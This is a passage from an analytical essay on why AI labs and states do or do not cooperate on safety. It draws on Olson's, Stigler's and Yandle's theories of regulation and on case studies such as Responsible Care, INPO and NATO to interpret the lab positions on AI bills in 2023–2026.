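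Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices. Every member of the main chemical trade association had to adopt it, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outside check was required. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could use.

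King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the government's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous substances. They estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and line of production, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare members with similar companies outside the programme.

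Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as Olson would have expected, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, and they could use membership as cover. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They found no evidence that the programme made its members better, though it may not have made them worse either.

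The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. If so, it improved the behaviour of non-members more than that of members.

INPO seems to have done much better. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessments of operators with the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

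Two industries are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the regulator and how much to weaker competition. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded that effective programmes usually draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

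Labs, like the nuclear operators, are few and have reason to fear one another's accidents, but they also compete hard, like the chemical companies. Labs have assessors who can publish their findings, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but these assessors can't order a shutdown.

### How states differ from labs

A government can push its own labs to cooperate by threatening to step in if they don't. It can compel them to take precautions, and it can permit or forbid their agreements. No authority has this power over governments. The United States and China could agree to slow AI development without anyone's permission, but no one could force them to keep the agreement.

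Ostrom found that many lasting commons rarely rely on outside enforcement, so the lack of an enforcer is less serious than it sounds. But members of these commons can usually monitor one another easily, and they can deny the resource to anyone who breaks the rules. States can impose trade sanctions on a country that breaks an AI agreement, but they can't stop it from benefiting from the added safety when other countries comply.

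States have a stronger reason than labs to pay for safety. In the earlier example, a $50 million test that was worth $10 billion to society was worth only $20 million to a lab. If a country would suffer a quarter of the harm, the same test is worth $2.5 billion to it. That country would pay for the test even if no other country did, which makes the group of states privileged in Olson's sense. However, it can require the test only of labs within its reach, and a disaster may start elsewhere.

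Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, studied how states share the cost of a public good, using the example of NATO, whose members all benefit when one of them strengthens the common defence. They predicted that larger members would pay more than their share, as in Olson's general model.

They ranked 14 members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the percentage of national product that each spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9 per cent, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Portugal was the main exception, thirteenth in size but second in spending. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so it had its own reason to keep a large army. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

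The members negotiated what percentage of the cost of depots, pipelines and other shared facilities each would pay, and here the larger countries gave a smaller share of their national income than the smaller ones did (the correlation was −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser thought the main reason was that each member paid only part of the cost of any addition, though smaller countries also gained because many of the facilities were on their soil. Friendly states could split the cost of a joint AI testing institute in the same way.

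The correlation between allies' size and their defence spending is weaker evidence of free riding than it seems. *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* (Oneal and Whatley, 1996) notes that most later studies had also found that larger allies spend proportionately more, but researchers had rarely checked whether the same was true of states outside alliances. If large states spend more even without allies, free riding may not be the reason.

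Olson and Zeckhauser also explained why allies should find cooperation easier than firms do. A firm gains when a rival goes bankrupt, but a country loses when an ally falls to a common enemy. That is encouraging for cooperation on AI among allies. But the United States and China are more like two competing labs than two members of NATO. Each sees the other as a military rival as well as a commercial one, so a precaution that slows one of them down may seem to help the other.

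Amodei's proposals for agreements with rival governments, as ABC News described them, take account of this. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be the hardest. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers.

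The comparison is less reassuring about verification. Satellites could count missile silos and can find large data centres, but their images don't show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or training its successor. A country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first, even if both would prefer the slower pace. To rule out cheating, each country would probably have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most closely guarded buildings.

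## Why some labs ask to be regulated

Labs that can't hold one another to an agreement could ask the government to bind them all. Sam Altman of OpenAI did roughly that before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He wanted a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit it.

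He thought the line would be easiest to draw by computing power, but he preferred to draw it by abilities such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules below the line for startups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", he said, because a small company might not survive a burden that OpenAI could handle.

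Participants at the hearing disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favoured one but warned that badly designed rules might "just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

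Olson explained why a few large firms can organise more easily than millions of consumers, but not which rules those firms will ask for, or why OpenAI and IBM would ask for different ones. His theory allows for industries that want government intervention, since one of his main examples is an industry lobbying for a tariff. But a tariff raises every producer's income, whereas a licence costs a company money and gives officials the power to shut it down.

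### How a costly rule can pay

The economist George Stigler offered part of the answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation for their own benefit and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. One of the most valuable benefits an industry can get is control over who may enter its market. Stigler pointed out that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938.

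Suppose a licence costs every AI company $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the licence, while a startup with revenue of $40 million would spend half. If the startups then closed and the lab earned an extra $100 million from their customers, it would gain $80 million after paying for the licence. But if the law exempted startups, the lab would pay its $20 million and get no protection from their competition.

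Stigler's theory doesn't explain why voters put up with such rules. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), suggested that the industry needs an ally with a moral argument. While reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist, he had been surprised to find that some companies feared losing the costly rules he wanted to remove.

His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could take the bootleggers' money and defend the law with the Baptists' arguments, and regulators found the law easy to administer.

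Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but a ban on drinking it would have ruined them. The Baptists also helped enforce the sales ban by complaining about any bar that opened on a Sunday.

The details of a regulation can also split an industry. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups, while western producers of low-sulphur coal lost much of their advantage. Both groups of producers were small enough to organise, on Olson's account, but the rule gave them opposite interests.

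The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in startups that such a cartel would hurt.

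In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal for regulation might be altruistic, but noted that OpenAI could gain an advantage by helping to write standards for everyone else. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation as well. Yandle also worried that companies could use official "sandboxes", where they try out new products alongside regulators, to learn what their rivals were developing.

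### Four explanations and what they predict

A lab might ask for regulation to keep out competitors, but it could have other reasons. It might want a rule that binds every lab, so that none loses business by being careful. It might prefer a weak national law to strict state ones, or want goodwill from politicians and the public. Labs with different motives should make different choices.

| Motive | What the lab should support | What would count against this motive |
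|---|---|---|
| Keeping out rivals | Rules that weigh more heavily on small or new companies | Support for exempting those companies |
| Binding every lab | Enforceable rules that cover all serious competitors | Opposition to such rules, or support for rules that nobody can enforce |
| Avoiding strict state laws | A weaker national law that overrides them | Support for strict state laws |
| Gaining goodwill | Regulation in general, while it is popular with those in power | Support for a costly bill that those in power dislike |

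Some labs' wish for regulation that binds every lab fits Olson's account of workers who voted to make union membership compulsory. It also follows from the earlier example of two competing companies, in which trust could no longer help once the payoff for exploiting a careful rival reached 12.

Suppose a law adds a fine of 5 for cutting corners. A company that cuts corners while its rival is careful now gets 7 instead of 12, so it does better by being careful and getting 10. If its rival cuts corners, doing the same brings 4 − 5 = −1, so being careful and getting 0 is still better. Both companies end up with 10 instead of 4, and neither pays the fine. A purely selfish company would vote for this law, and would want it to be strict, since a fine of 1 would leave cutting corners as the better choice.

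### What labs did between 2022 and 2025

Altman asked senators to spare startups from the regulation he proposed in 2023, so the proposal doesn't look much like an attempt to shut them out. A capability threshold could still protect the leading labs from challengers large enough to cross it. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said that having few companies at the frontier had both benefits and dangers. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch.

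Altman was less welcoming of the EU's AI Act. Documents that *Time* magazine published in June 2023 showed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials over the act in 2022. It argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries heavier duties. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. This doesn't quite contradict his Senate testimony, because the high-risk category mostly concerned uses such as hiring and credit, not the dangerous abilities he had described there. But OpenAI tried to narrow the act even though it would have bound Google as well.

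California's bill SB 1047 provided a better test in 2024. It was aimed mainly at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety plans and a way to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the competing lab xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

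The bill would have bound all the main American labs and left most startups alone. If OpenAI mainly wanted a common rule, the bill was a chance to get one when Congress was not close to passing anything comparable. OpenAI's opposition fits a preference for national rules or a wish to avoid the cost. Anthropic's qualified support is much more consistent with wanting to bind every lab.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states responded to the controversy by writing bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability. One was California's SB 53, which would require large developers to publish their safety and security protocols. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, arguing that competition might otherwise tempt labs to disclose less. In August, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that accepted certain federal or European commitments as complying with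 California's rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

Anthropic's reasoning was close to Olson's, but the law it endorsed required little change from the company, which already published a safety policy. The law required more of rivals that didn't, so a company seeking a competitive advantage might have supported it too.

By May 2025, Altman had changed his message. On 8 May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). Asked whether a federal agency should set AI standards, he said he didn't think it was necessary, though it could help. He wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this message with his call for licences two years earlier.

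OpenAI still had competitors two years later, so the motives of keeping them out or binding them should have been at least as strong as before. The audience had changed more, since President Trump had returned to office promising to remove barriers to AI, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed European-style rules. Altman may have changed his mind for other reasons, but the wish for goodwill best explains the timing. At the end of the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal had remarked that many industries say they favour rules and then object to every actual rule, but he thought Altman and the other witnesses were more sincere.

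### Rival political funds

In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched to oppose AI regulation. It had more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the PAC. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

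By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores lost his congressional primary, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. A newer safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

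Anthropic's gift is hard to explain as a bid for goodwill from those in power, because the White House opposed state AI laws at the time. It could still have pleased customers and employees. The gift is also evidence against the idea that labs share one political interest. Olson distinguishes groups by their objective, which helps explain why labs' interests can differ. Labs share an interest in avoiding a cost that falls on all of them, but a rule that changes their positions relative to one another can divide them, as the scrubber rule divided the coal industry.

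Labs are divided internally as well. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to the safety side. Olson treated a firm as a single member of its group, a simplification that works badly when a company's employees donate to defeat the candidates its president supports.

Smaller companies and their investors mostly preferred fewer rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and venture capitalists welcoming Trump's hands-off approach in October 2026. If regulation protects large labs from startups, we would expect startups to oppose it, but they might oppose any rule that raised their costs.

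### The bills of 2026

The most prominent federal proposal before this autumn was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required independent audits of the largest developers. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

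On 15 September Lehane announced that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never before supported a federal requirement of this kind. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate. This support is equally consistent with wanting to bind every lab and with wanting to replace state laws, since the bill would have done both.

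These motives are easier to tell apart in the labs' responses to state bills. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. It put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The labs disagreed even though OpenAI had endorsed the principle of independent evaluation in Washington.

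The campaigners in Yandle's Baptist role made their own demands rather than simply supporting the labs. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

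Anthropic had been the best example of a lab seeking a common rule, but it damaged that reputation in October, when *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves and the government could never set standards for them, so labs could choose the least demanding evaluator. The Commerce Department would need a court's approval to block a dangerous model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

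A lab that wants protection from careless rivals should want a rule that someone can enforce. Anthropic's draft would have made enforcement difficult, which suggests that the company cared more about limiting what the government could do to it. Hashim attributed this priority to the company's experience as a target of the Trump administration. This motive differs from wanting to escape state laws, and a company can have it while sincerely worrying about AI. The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

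By early December Congress had three bills that would make these motives easier to tell apart. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, with evaluators inside companies | Leaves them in force |
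| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Leaves them in force |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes close to the licensing Altman requested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree to a similar limit on capability growth.

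OpenAI's September endorsement doesn't carry over to these bills, because it covered only parts of a version that overrode state laws. OpenAI has good reason to support the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act if it wants a rule that binds every lab, but none of the three bills would help if it mainly wants relief from state laws. On the record so far, the wish for a common rule explains some of Anthropic's choices and fewer of OpenAI's. A desire for national rules and political goodwill explains OpenAI's positions better than a plan to keep out startups does.

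### Two problems with Yandle's reading

Yandle's theory can be made to fit almost anything. One can use it to explain a lab's support for a rule as a wish to burden rivals, or its opposition as a wish to avoid the cost. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper, calls the phenomenon "universal" and extends it to companies that resist deregulation. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere". If they are behind every rule, finding them behind AI regulation doesn't show that it is unusually suspect.

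His attention to details makes the theory easier to test, because he listed signs that bootleggers are at work, such as stricter standards for new factories than for old ones. The AI bills have tended to do the opposite and exempt smaller developers. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and ArcaMax reported that the duty to publish a safety framework began at $500 million. Neither threshold helps a large lab shut out a new startup.

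Regulation might still help a leading lab against a mid-sized rival. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue from a company just above the higher threshold of $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent from a lab with revenue of $50 billion. Whether this matters depends on the actual cost of compliance and on who would otherwise challenge the leading labs, both of which can be estimated without knowing Altman's motives.

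A sponsor's motive also doesn't show whether a rule is good. The scrubber rule was wasteful because it made power stations clean smoke that was already fairly clean, and it would have been just as wasteful if no coal company had gained from it. A licensing rule that prevented a catastrophe would be worth having even if OpenAI had supported it to make money. Being suspicious of the sponsor is a good reason to read the bill closely, particularly the parts on who must comply, who chooses the auditors and who can stop a release. Critics of Anthropic's draft objected to those parts, even though its sponsor had a strong reputation for safety.
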